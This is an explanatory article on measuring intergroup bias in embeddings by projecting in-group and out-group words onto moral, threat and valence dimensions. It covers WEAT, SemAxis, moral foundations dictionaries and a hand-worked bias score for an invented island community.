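# Measuring intergroup bias in language-model embeddings by projecting group words onto moral and threat poles

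## What the measurement asks and what it is built from

Language models represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers use this property to look for intergroup bias, the tendency to judge one's own group more favourably than others. They take words for a community's own group (the in-group) and for a group it sets itself apart from (the out-group), then measure where both sets of words fall between opposite poles, such as moral and immoral or safe and dangerous.

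For example, a researcher studying American party politics might gather several years of online comments by conservatives and test whether "democrat" and "liberal" lie closer to "immoral" and "dangerous" than "republican" and "conservative" do, then check whether liberals' comments show the reverse. *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* (Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel, 2025) tests the moral half of this question on comments from more than a million Reddit users. On each side, words more closely tied to that side's politics tended to lie nearer the moral pole. Despite such differences, the two sides' moral associations also agree a great deal. *Moral consensus and divergence in partisan language use* (Rim, Berman and Leong, 2023) finds that the moral associations of words on seven political topics, such as abortion and immigration, correlated at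 0.96 between liberal and conservative sources.

### Favour for one's own group, hostility to others

A group can score higher than its rivals in its own text because its members praise themselves, disparage the others, or both. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether the two go together. William Graham Sumner held in 1906 that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders have the same source. Gordon Allport disagreed in 1954, arguing that attachment to one's own group comes first and is compatible with attitudes toward outsiders ranging from mild warmth to hatred.

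Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, reviewed the evidence and agreed with Allport. In a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that Brewer had run with Donald Campbell, almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness. But how highly a group rated itself had essentially no correlation with how much social distance it kept from outsiders. Laboratory studies also found that people who divide rewards between two arbitrary groups favour their own, but that this favouritism almost disappears when they hand out burdens instead.

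Favouritism can do harm even without open dislike. Brewer cites research in which out-group members got less help in ambiguous situations and less benefit of the doubt, though no one showed open dislike of them. A gap between two groups' scores can therefore have quite different causes.

### Why morality and threat get scales of their own

The simplest measurement would place group words on a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant, which researchers call valence. This scale would not measure immorality and danger separately. An earthquake is unpleasant and dangerous but not immoral, and a charming swindler is immoral but can be pleasant company.

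The distinction matters for groups. Brewer describes moral superiority and perceived threat as separate ways that attachment to one's own group can lead to hostility toward others. As a group grows, its customs take on moral authority, and its members come to feel contempt for people who live by other rules. Contempt goes with avoidance, and groups have lived side by side in mutual contempt for long periods without fighting. Threat, however, ties loyalty to one's own group to fear of the other. Brewer cites a South African study in which Duckitt and Mphuthing found that Black Africans who identified more strongly with their own group held more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners. They found no such link for attitudes toward English-speaking Whites, and concluded that only the prejudice against Afrikaners stemmed from perceived conflict. A scale of liking would detect both prejudices but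 would not show this difference between them.

The morality, threat and valence scales still overlap. Stewart and Morris (2021), in *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group*, measured moral concern, attitudes and perceived threat separately, with Britons as the in-group and immigrants as the out-group. People whose moral concern favored Britons more strongly also showed more bias in their attitudes and perceived more threat from immigrants. So a researcher who finds the out-group nearer "immoral" has to ask how much of that result reflects simple dislike, which is why Rim and colleagues scored words on morality, threat and valence side by side.

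Intergroup threat theory, the standard account of threat, grew out of earlier work on groups that compete for scarce resources. It distinguishes realistic threats to a group's safety, health, wealth or political power from symbolic threats to its values, traditions or identity. As *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK’s mass public vaccination programme* explains, people can feel either kind on behalf of the whole group or as individuals who belong to it. One out-group can provoke both kinds. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* gives the example of migrant workers from poorer post-Soviet republics, whom Russians may see as rivals for low-wage jobs and, since many are Muslim, as people with different values.

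The theory concerns perceived threats, whether or not they are real. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* cites a German study in which people's estimates of the share of immigrants in the country predicted their attitudes, but the actual share did not. This focus on perception suits a measurement made on text, which can only pick up what people write about a group, not what the group does.

Some evidence suggests that realistic and symbolic threat affect language differently. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents conversed under varying levels of threat. Realistic threat raised the rate of hateful language about twice as much as symbolic threat did (coefficients of 0.98 and 0.46). The two had nearly equal effects on moral language about loyalty, authority and purity (0.33 and 0.31). Because the speakers were simulated,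 the result is only a hint about human speakers. But it suggests that a scale from "safe" to "dangerous", which is closest to realistic threat, will not capture everything people mean by a threatening group. Symbolic threat also overlaps with morality, since according to the Russian study it is more closely tied to moral judgments of out-groups than realistic threat is.

### How words become vectors, and how to compare them

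An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent a word or a stretch of text. In word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, a program first gives every word a random vector. It then works through a corpus, the body of text it learns from, without being given any definitions. At each word it adjusts the numbers slightly so that the word's vector better predicts its neighbours, the words within a few places of it, and assigns lower probability to words drawn at random. After many millions of adjustments, two words that occur among the same neighbours have similar vectors, even if they never occur together.

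The vectors therefore capture association, which is cruder than opinion. If a community uses "liberals" and "corruption" in similar kinds of sentences, the vectors for the two words move closer together. A sentence denying that liberals are corrupt puts nearly the same words around "liberals" as a sentence claiming that they are.

Word2vec produces static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. This is a drawback for a word like "right", because a single vector blends its senses of a political camp, a direction and "correct". Contextual embeddings, which arrived in the late 2010s with models such as BERT, give a word a different vector in every sentence. A large language model contains both kinds. It looks up a fixed starting vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) in a table, then revises that vector through dozens of layers using the surrounding text. The vector at a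 given layer is the token's hidden state.

To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

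In a two-dimensional example, each word is an arrow from the centre of a map. The arrow for "moral" ends three steps east and four north, and the arrow for "immoral" ends three steps west and four north. The northward part of each arrow represents the subject the words share, since people use both when they discuss ethics. This shared part makes their cosine similarity positive, at 0.28, even though the words are opposites. Subtracting "immoral" from "moral" removes the shared part and leaves an arrow pointing due east. Such an arrow between two poles is called a dimension, and a word's position along it is its projection.

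In one community, the in-group word lies five steps east and twelve north on the map, so its cosine similarity with the eastward arrow is 0.38. The out-group word lies due north and scores 0. In a second community, the in-group word lies due north and the out-group word lies five steps west and twelve north, which gives it a score of −0.38. The gap between in-group and out-group is 0.38 in both communities. If due north is neutral, the first community views itself positively and its rivals neutrally, while the second views itself neutrally and its rivals negatively. The gap alone can't distinguish Brewer's two kinds of bias, but the positions of the two words give a clue.

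Researchers usually represent a pole or a group by averaging the vectors of several words rather than relying on one. Each vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and averaging means adding the vectors position by position and dividing by how many there are. "Liberal" can also mean generous, and "left-wing" can also describe part of a football pitch, so averaging their vectors dilutes those senses and keeps more of the political meaning they share. The same method works within a language model. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, put each word into four short prompts, averaged the hidden states across the tokens of each prompt, and then averaged the four results into one vector per word.

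Kozlowski and Boutyline also measured the angles between 32 whole dimensions, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Many pairs were far from perpendicular, and the main pattern the dimensions shared was a general contrast between good and bad, as in people's ratings of words. So the vectors show an overlap between morality and liking similar to the one psychologists find with questionnaires.

### Writers, stored associations and behaviour

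A bias score is calculated from vectors. Researchers have used such scores as evidence of the attitudes of the people who wrote a corpus, the associations stored in a model, and the model's behavior in use. A score can be accurate about one of these and misleading about another.

Inferences about writers are most direct when a researcher trains a new embedding only on one community's text. Even then, the vectors reflect what people chose to write in a particular place. Mamakos and colleagues compared the *same* right-wing users in two settings. The correlation between right-wing and moral associations was 0.40 in forums full of fellow partisans and 0.12 in forums about topics such as music and parenting. These people seem unlikely to have changed their convictions between forums. The researchers suggest self-censorship as one possible explanation but don't claim to have shown it.

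A large language model learns from millions of writers who belong to no single side, so the score describes associations stored in the model. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that separates Republican from Democratic text. The direction correctly ranks a pair of tweets, one from each party, about 94% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model represents party, but no evidence that it favours one. Testing for favouritism would require measuring where each party falls between good and bad poles.

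A model's behaviour can be measured without looking at its vectors. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, told a model that it was, say, a white person, and asked it to estimate how strongly someone felt an emotion in a described experience, such as sadness after dozens of job rejections. They varied the identities of both the model and the person across 6,050 such events. Llama 3.1 8B predicted stronger feelings when the two identities matched; for nationality, matching pairs scored 2.40 standard deviations above the others. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figure for nationality was 0.33 and the figure for religion was slightly negative. The standard deviation is calculated across pairs of identities, so a large figure means that matching pairs stand out clearly, but gives little indication of how many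 points separate them from the others on the original scale. The prompt assigns the in-group, since a language model has no nationality of its own.

Stored associations affect behaviour. When Tam strengthened or removed the partisan component while the model was writing, the output shifted systematically. But the size of the effect can differ greatly between models with similar associations. Kozlowski and Boutyline nudged words along their dimensions inside two Llama models, then asked each model to choose between opposites such as "beautiful" and "ugly" for the word in question. The vectors of the small model (3 billion parameters) and the large one (70 billion) matched human ratings about equally well, but the nudges moved the large model's answers only about a tenth as far.

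### Four choices in every study

Whichever of these a researcher wants, the work requires a corpus, a list of group words, a list of pole words and a formula. Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2024) describe all four in the working paper that preceded their article of the same title.

The corpus was Reddit comments from 2006 to 2022, with at most 50 per user in each type of forum so that the most active users would not dominate. The group words were six pairs, including "republican" and "democrat", "conservatism" and "liberalism", and "right-wing" and "left-wing". The pole words were 18 pairs, three for morality in general, such as "ethical" and "unethical", and fifteen for particular moral concerns, such as "loyalty" and "treason".

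They scaled every listed word's vector to length one, subtracted within each pair, averaged the differences, and took the cosine similarity of each word in the vocabulary with that average. They did this once for partisanship and once for morality, then correlated the two sets of scores across the vocabulary. A simple bias score needs only the group words. It is the mean projection of the in-group words on the moral dimension minus that of the out-group words.

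## From rating scales to a direction between opposite words, 1957 to 2019

Psychologists placed groups between opposite words long before researchers did so with vectors. In their 1957 book *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum described the semantic differential. A respondent marks where a concept, such as "politician" or "immigrant", falls on a line between two opposite adjectives, such as fair and unfair. According to Simply Psychology's *Semantic Differential Scale*, the line usually has seven points, though some studies use five or nine.

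These ratings yield a bias score. Suppose members of a community rate their own group 6 on average, on a scale from 1 (immoral) to 7 (moral), and rate a rival group 3. Their bias score is the difference, three points in favour of their own group. Embedding methods compute the same kind of difference from text.

Osgood and his colleagues collected ratings on many adjective pairs and looked for pairs whose ratings rose and fell together. They found three factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation accounted for the largest share of the variation, much like the good–bad contrast that Kozlowski and Boutyline later found in language models.

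People who fill in a rating scale know what the researcher is asking and can tone down their answers. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998, makes this harder by timing people as they sort words with two keys as fast as possible. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and psychologists read the difference in speed as a sign that people associate the two. When Greenwald and colleagues used first names instead of flowers and insects, people sorted faster if European American names shared a key with pleasant words than if African American names did.

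Psychologists still dispute what the delay measures. Rothermund and Wentura, for example, argue that people simplify the task by focusing on whichever categories stand out, in which case a delay need not reflect dislike.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, kept the IAT's word lists and replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two sets of group words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is

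s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If a name has an average cosine similarity of 0.20 with the pleasant words and 0.12 with the unpleasant ones, its association is 0.08. The test statistic adds up the associations in each group and subtracts:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

Some later accounts, including *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), use means here instead of sums. WEAT requires the groups to have equal numbers of words, so this only divides the statistic by a constant.

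A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. The researcher pools the group words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split:

p = share of splits (X′, Y′) for which S(X′, Y′, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)

If the group labels made no difference, a random split would often match the real one. Sixteen words can be split into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, but 64 words can be split into two groups of 32 in more than 10^18 ways, so a program can only approximate the share of splits that match. The paper's text describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the group words, as does a recent restatement in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026).

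The effect size expresses the gap in standard deviations:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each, which GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. These are the results for pleasant and unpleasant words:

| Group words | Words per group | Words per pole | IAT effect size | WEAT effect size | WEAT p below |
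|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 25 | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10^−7 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | 25 | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10^−7 |
| European American, African American names | 32 | 25 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10^−8 |
| The same, names from a hiring study | 16 | 25 | – | 1.50 | 10^−4 |
| The same, shorter pole lists | 16 | 8 | – | 1.28 | 10^−3 |
| Young people's, old people's names | 8 | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10^−2 |

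In the hiring study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. The WEAT result shows that the same names differ in how strongly they are associated with pleasant words in web text. This fits the idea that recruiters' associations affected their choices, but it isn't direct evidence of what any recruiter was thinking.

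The IAT and WEAT columns aren't comparable, because the standard deviation and p-value describe variation in people's reaction times in the IAT and variation among words in WEAT. The first draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), compares the embedding to an average over everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to see how those people differ. A p-value of 10^−8 therefore means that the two lists of names separate very cleanly, but it doesn't measure how many writers share the association.

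The pleasant list includes "loyal" and "honest" alongside "rainbow" and "vacation", and the unpleasant list includes "murder" and "assault" alongside "stink". A group could score badly because the corpus links it to dishonesty, violence or just ugliness, so this test can't separate morality from threat. The researchers also dropped some African American names that were too rare in the corpus, along with an equal number of European American names chosen at random.

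The names test also doesn't measure intergroup bias, since the web has no single in-group. But Caliskan and colleagues pointed out that researchers could compare different groups' biases using large corpora written by each group's members. Later studies made this comparison between opposing political communities.

### From a test to a direction

WEAT gives one result for each set of word lists. To place any word in the vocabulary between two poles, a researcher needs a direction. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, built one for gender to remove stereotypes from embeddings. They started from the known property that subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". If such differences all point roughly the same way, their shared direction represents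 gender.

In practice, the differences between the vectors for paired female and male words aren't parallel. "Man" is also an exclamation, and "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. So Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". When they used single pairs to sort words that crowd workers had supplied as female or male by definition, "she" and "he" sorted 92% correctly, and "Mary" and "John" only 75%. They also projected the names of occupations onto the line from "he" to "she". The positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' judgements of how stereotypically female or male each job was. The correlation was higher, at 0.81, between the positions in two embeddings built from different text with different algorithms.

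The same procedure can be used for opposites unrelated to gender. In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) applied it to 732 pairs, from "clean" and "dirty" to "respectful" and "disrespectful". They took antonyms from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and removed near-duplicates and pairs that most crowd workers didn't consider opposites. For each remaining pair, they averaged the vectors at each pole, subtracted one average from the other, and scored every word by its cosine similarity with the difference.

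Results from a single-word pole depend heavily on the word chosen, so they widened each pole with the word's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. They tested this on the contrast between positive and negative words, measuring the chance that a randomly chosen positive word would score above a randomly chosen negative one. Across 100 pairs of single words, the average was 78.2%, with "good" and "bad" at 92.4% and "happy" and "evil" at 67.2%. Widening the poles raised the average to 80.6% and the worst result to just over 71%. Ten hand-picked words per pole reached 92.2%. Words with the most extreme ratings in two existing sentiment dictionaries reached only 77.8% and 67.5%, so a word that people rate as extremely positive isn't necessarily a good pole word.

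Widening the poles with nearest neighbours can add a word to the wrong pole, because opposites appear in similar contexts. The nearest neighbours of "good", for example, can include "bad". If "bad" is also at the other pole, and both poles have the same number of words, its two contributions cancel. The dimension then depends entirely on the remaining words, which the researcher did not choose.

Sociologists used the same geometry to study culture. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans built dimensions for gender, class and race from six to ten word pairs each, such as "rich" and "poor". They saw the method as a relative of Osgood's semantic differential that needs no respondents, so a researcher can apply it to texts by people long dead and add a new scale without running a new survey.

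To check the positions, they asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, including foods, sports and jobs, on scales from 0 to 100, such as how feminine or masculine a steak is. Across four embeddings, the ratings correlated with the items' projections at 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, 0.40 to 0.60 for class and 0.17 to 0.70 for race. The lowest figure came from an embedding trained on books, where converting the text to lowercase had left only four usable pairs for race. This is good evidence that the method works for gender, but it may not work as well for a moral or threat dimension, since it did much worse for class on the same text.

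The method also worked best where people saw large differences. On race, the Google News embedding correctly ordered every pair of first names that differed significantly in the survey. For clothing, where the survey found little racial association, it ordered only 51.8% of pairs correctly, which is about chance. The method will probably have similar trouble measuring mild biases.

These dimensions describe only a small part of each word's meaning. In the Google News embedding, gender accounts for 0.57% of the variation among all words, and even the direction with the most variation accounts for 3.65%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that reducing the vectors to Osgood's three factors would lose most of their cultural information.

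### Ways to compute the dimension

The studies above use more than one method to compute a dimension. In the table, a₁ to aₙ are the vectors for the words at one pole, and b₁ to bₙ are the vectors for the words at the other.

| Method | Computation | Does it matter which words form a pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of pair differences | average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) | No, unless the researcher rescales each difference |
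| Difference of pole averages | average of the a vectors − average of the b vectors | There are no pairs |
| First principal component | the direction g of length one with the largest sum of (g · (aᵢ − bᵢ))² | Yes |
| Linear classifier | the weights of a boundary separating the a vectors from the b vectors | There are no pairs |

Erk and Apidianaki (2024) report in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* that the most common way to find a direction between opposite words is to average the vector differences between pairs of them. One of their examples is close to the threat dimension. It is a danger scale that earlier researchers built from "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at one end and "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at the other.

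A principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled their ten differences to length one and found that a single direction explained most of the variation among them. Standard software usually subtracts the average of all the vectors first, which would remove the direction the ten differences share. The formula in Bolukbasi and colleagues instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from its two words, which preserves the contrast within the pair. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which end corresponds to which pole.

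In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) trained a classifier to separate WEAT's 25 pleasant words from its 25 unpleasant words. The classifier finds the boundary with the widest possible margin between the two sets, and its weights form an arrow perpendicular to that boundary. The words nearest the boundary determine where it lies, whereas a difference of averages gives every word equal weight. The researchers chose this method because a few very large numbers can dominate cosine similarity in contextual embeddings. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open language model, word positions from the classifier correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.56 for WEAT's cosine-based association.

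Researchers who have ratings can fit the dimension to them directly. Given people's danger ratings, such as 2.1 for a dolphin and 4.9 for a tiger, Erk and Apidianaki look for the direction along which the words' positions best match the ratings, and combine it with the direction from the pole words. Adding the ratings helped most where the pole words alone had worked badly. The method suits the danger of animals better than the morality of political groups, where the raters' own prejudices would become part of the dimension.

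### How WEAT relates to the dimension

WEAT and the projection method look like different measurements, but they are nearly the same. Suppose every word vector has length one. Then the cosine similarity of two words is just their dot product, the top of the cosine fraction. WEAT's association becomes

s(w, A, B) = mean of (w · a) − mean of (w · b)

A dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, so w moves outside:

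s(w, A, B) = w · (ā − b̄) = w · D

Here ā and b̄ are the averages of the two poles' vectors, and D, their difference, is the dimension. The cosine similarity of w with D is the same dot product divided by the length of D, since w has length one:

cos(w, D) = (w · D) / ‖D‖ = s(w, A, B) / ‖D‖

‖D‖ is constant within a model, so both methods rank the words in the same order and produce the same effect size and p-value. But ‖D‖ varies between models, and with one word per pole, its square is 2 − 2cos(a, b). If "moral" and "immoral" have a cosine similarity of 0.7 in one model and 0.3 in another, ‖D‖ is 0.77 in the first and 1.18 in the second. A word whose cosine with the dimension is 0.20 in both models would then have a WEAT association of 0.15 in the first and 0.24 in the second.

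Both versions have drawbacks. WEAT's association is small when a corpus hardly distinguishes the two poles. The cosine version corrects for this, but when ‖D‖ is very small, the direction may be mostly noise, and the correction hides that. Reporting ‖D‖ alongside the score would let readers check for this problem.

The equality no longer holds if a researcher averages the vectors without first scaling them to length one, because longer vectors then have more influence on the average.

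The question of pairing has an equally short answer. With n words at each pole,

(1/n) × sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) × sum of aᵢ − (1/n) × sum of bᵢ = ā − b̄

How the opposite words are paired does not affect the resulting dimension. Matching "moral" with "immoral" and "ethical" with "unethical" gives exactly the same dimension as matching "moral" with "unethical" and "ethical" with "immoral". Mamakos and colleagues would have obtained the same moral dimension however they had matched the moral words in their 18 pairs with the immoral ones.

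How the words are paired matters if the researcher scales each difference to length one before averaging. A pair whose words are close together in the embedding then counts as much as a pair whose words are far apart, and those distances depend on which words are paired. Pairing also matters for principal components, because the calculation squares each pair's contribution before summing.

### A bias score worked by hand

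The example below uses invented vectors for an imaginary island community. Each vector has four numbers, chosen so that its length is 1. For "islander", the squares of its numbers are 0.25, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.01, which add up to 1.

| Role | Word | Invented vector |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pole | moral | (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) |
| Moral pole | ethical | (0.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0.5) |
| Immoral pole | immoral | (−0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7) |
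| Immoral pole | unethical | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.7) |
| In-group | islander | (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.1) |
| In-group | villager | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Out-group | mainlander | (0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5) |
| Out-group | foreigner | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3) |

Start by averaging each pole. The moral pole is (0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3) and the immoral pole is (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7). Subtracting the second from the first gives the dimension:

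D = (0.6, 0, 0, −0.4)

The middle numbers, which the poles share, cancel. The length of D is √(0.36 + 0.16) = √0.52 = 0.72.

Next, take each group word's dot product with D and divide it by 0.72 to get the projection:

| Word | Dot product with D | Projection (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| islander | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.26 | 0.36 |
| villager | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0.14 |
| mainlander | 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.14 | −0.19 |
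| foreigner | 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.06 | −0.08 |

The in-group words average 0.25 and the out-group words average −0.14. The bias score is 0.25 − (−0.14) = 0.39.

WEAT's formula gives the dot products in the middle column. "Islander" has cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.72 with the moral words, an average of 0.84. Its similarities with the immoral words are 0.62 and 0.54, an average of 0.58. The difference is 0.26, as in the table. The gap between the groups on this scale is 0.18 − (−0.10) = 0.28, which is 0.39 times the length of D.

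Studies that report "projections" may use another scale. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues divide the dot product by the square of the dimension's length, which would give "islander" a score of 0.26 / 0.52 = 0.50. The same word in the same model can therefore score 0.26, 0.36 or 0.50, so raw scores from two papers can't be meaningfully compared without checking the formulas.

The example also confirms that the choice of pairs does not change the average difference. "Moral" minus "immoral" is (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6) and "ethical" minus "unethical" is (0.4, 0, 0, −0.2), and their average is D. Pairing the words crosswise gives (0.6, −0.2, 0.4, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.2, −0.4, −0.2), which also average to D. If the researcher first scales each difference to length one, the natural pairs still give a bias score of 0.39, but the crosswise pairs give 0.41.

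### What the sign and size mean

A positive score means the in-group words lie closer to the moral end than the out-group words, and a negative score means the opposite. Reversing the order of subtraction for either the groups or the poles flips the sign.

The sign of a single word's projection is harder to interpret than the gap between two groups, because zero needn't be a neutral point. It only means that the word's vector is at right angles to the dimension, so the islanders' 0.25 and the mainlanders' −0.14 don't necessarily show praise and condemnation. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of zero, though "female" lay further along. Subtracting one group's projection from the other's removes any shift the two share. To judge whether a community praises itself or disparages its rivals, a researcher would need a better baseline than zero,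 such as the average projection of ordinary words for people.

Each projection must lie between −1 and 1, so a bias score can in theory run from −2 to 2. Scores in real embeddings are much smaller, and 0.39 would be very large, because two unrelated directions among hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. The average absolute cosine between two of SemAxis's 732 axes was 0.062. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupation words had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction, which they considered substantial.

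The permutation test adds little for lists this short, because four group words allow only six splits. The real split has the largest statistic of the six, but even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six. With four words per group, the chance would fall to one in 70. The test reshuffles only the group words, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change with different text. To estimate that, Kozlowski and colleagues suggest resampling the corpus. The researcher draws 20 new corpora of the original size from its texts, with replacement, trains an embedding on each and computes the score. The second-lowest and second-highest scores bound a 90% interval.

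Unlike the bias score, the effect size measures the difference between the groups relative to the spread of the individual words' associations. In the island example, the four WEAT associations have a standard deviation of 0.154, so d = 0.28 / 0.154 = 1.82. The effect size is high because the two words within each group have similar scores. Software that computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of words would give 1.58.

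In a second invented model, the in-group words have projections of 0.70 and −0.02, and the out-group words 0.10 and −0.30. The averages are 0.34 and −0.10, so the bias score is 0.44, higher than the first model's 0.39. But the projections vary far more within each group. The standard deviation across all four words is 0.365, which gives an effect size of only 1.21. The second model is therefore more biased than the first by mean difference but less biased by effect size.

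A little algebra shows how far the two measures can diverge. With equal groups, the variance across all the group words is the average variance within the groups plus the square of half the gap. Writing v for the variance within groups and g for the gap,

d = g / √(v + g²/4)

As v shrinks toward zero, d approaches 2 whatever the size of the gap, which is why Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give 2.0 as the maximum. If the in-group words scored 0.011 and 0.009 and the out-group words −0.009 and −0.011, the gap would be only 0.02 but the effect size would be 1.99. An effect size near 2 shows that the two groups' scores hardly overlap, which can happen even when the bias is tiny.

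The ceiling also makes the usual labels misleading. Psychologists call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but those labels are meant for the ordinary version of the statistic, which divides by the spread *within* groups and has no upper limit. WEAT's 1.41 for European American and African American names is about 2.0 on that scale. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites their proof as a reason to treat WEAT results with caution.

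The mean difference is the more natural measure for comparing how strongly two communities favour themselves, provided the researcher also reports the individual words' positions. The effect size helps show whether the words agree. Its one advantage for comparing models is that it stays the same when every association is multiplied by the same number. Models differ widely in how tightly their vectors cluster. Ono and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.192 between randomly sampled vectors in GloVe and 0.997 in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In a space like GPT-2's, all differences between cosines are tiny, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales them to a readable size.

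It can't correct distortions that affect some words more than others. Ono and colleagues transformed the vectors of seven models so that they varied equally in every direction, then reran WEAT's ten standard tests on each model. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell.

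## Choosing words for morality and for threat, 2009 to 2024

A bias score depends on its pole words as much as on its formula. If the immoral pole consists of "filthy" and "disgusting", a group may score badly because people often mention it alongside disease. The same group could score well in the same corpus if the pole words were "unjust" and "corrupt". Researchers who study morality usually start from dictionaries that psychologists compiled to count moral language. Threat researchers have less to start from, because the best-known dictionary contains words for danger but none for safety.

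### Dictionaries of moral words

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham set out in 2007, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has a virtue end and a vice end, such as loyalty and betrayal. In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek proposed the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which *Polarization and Morality* (2024) describes as a collection of words and word stems for each foundation. The stem "obscen", for example, covers "obscene" and "obscenity". Researchers have mostly used the dictionary with word-counting software to measure how often a text contains each kind of moral language.

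Graham and colleagues also found that liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five foundations about equally. A list of pole words made up mostly of fairness words would describe liberals' morality better than conservatives', so the mix of words affects comparisons between the two groups.

Two later dictionaries relied less on the judgement of a few experts. According to *How Polarized are Online Conversations about Childhood?* (2024), experts proposed words for a 2019 revision, Frimer and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how typical each word was of its foundation, and crowd workers checked the results. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Hopp and colleagues published in 2021, replaced lists with crowd-sourced ratings. Mamakos and colleagues explain that it gives each word a number from 0 to 1 for its relevance to each of the five foundations.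 For example, it rates "tortured" as highly relevant to care and "employed" as irrelevant.

A word's relevance to morality doesn't show whether it describes virtue or vice, since "friendly" and "hostile" are equally relevant. The extended dictionary therefore also gives each word a sentiment score from −1 to 1. The 2009 dictionary provides two opposite poles, but researchers using the extended dictionary have to use sentiment to decide which pole a word belongs to, so the moral dimension partly measures valence from the start.

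Two communities can mean different things by the same word, whichever dictionary it comes from. *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric* finds that liberal and conservative politicians use similar moral terms but attach systematically different meanings to the values behind them.

### From a dictionary to a dimension

A moral foundation's dimension can be computed as the average vector of its virtue words minus the average vector of its vice words. *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News* (Mokhberian et al., 2020) scored news headlines on such dimensions using a method called FrameAxis.

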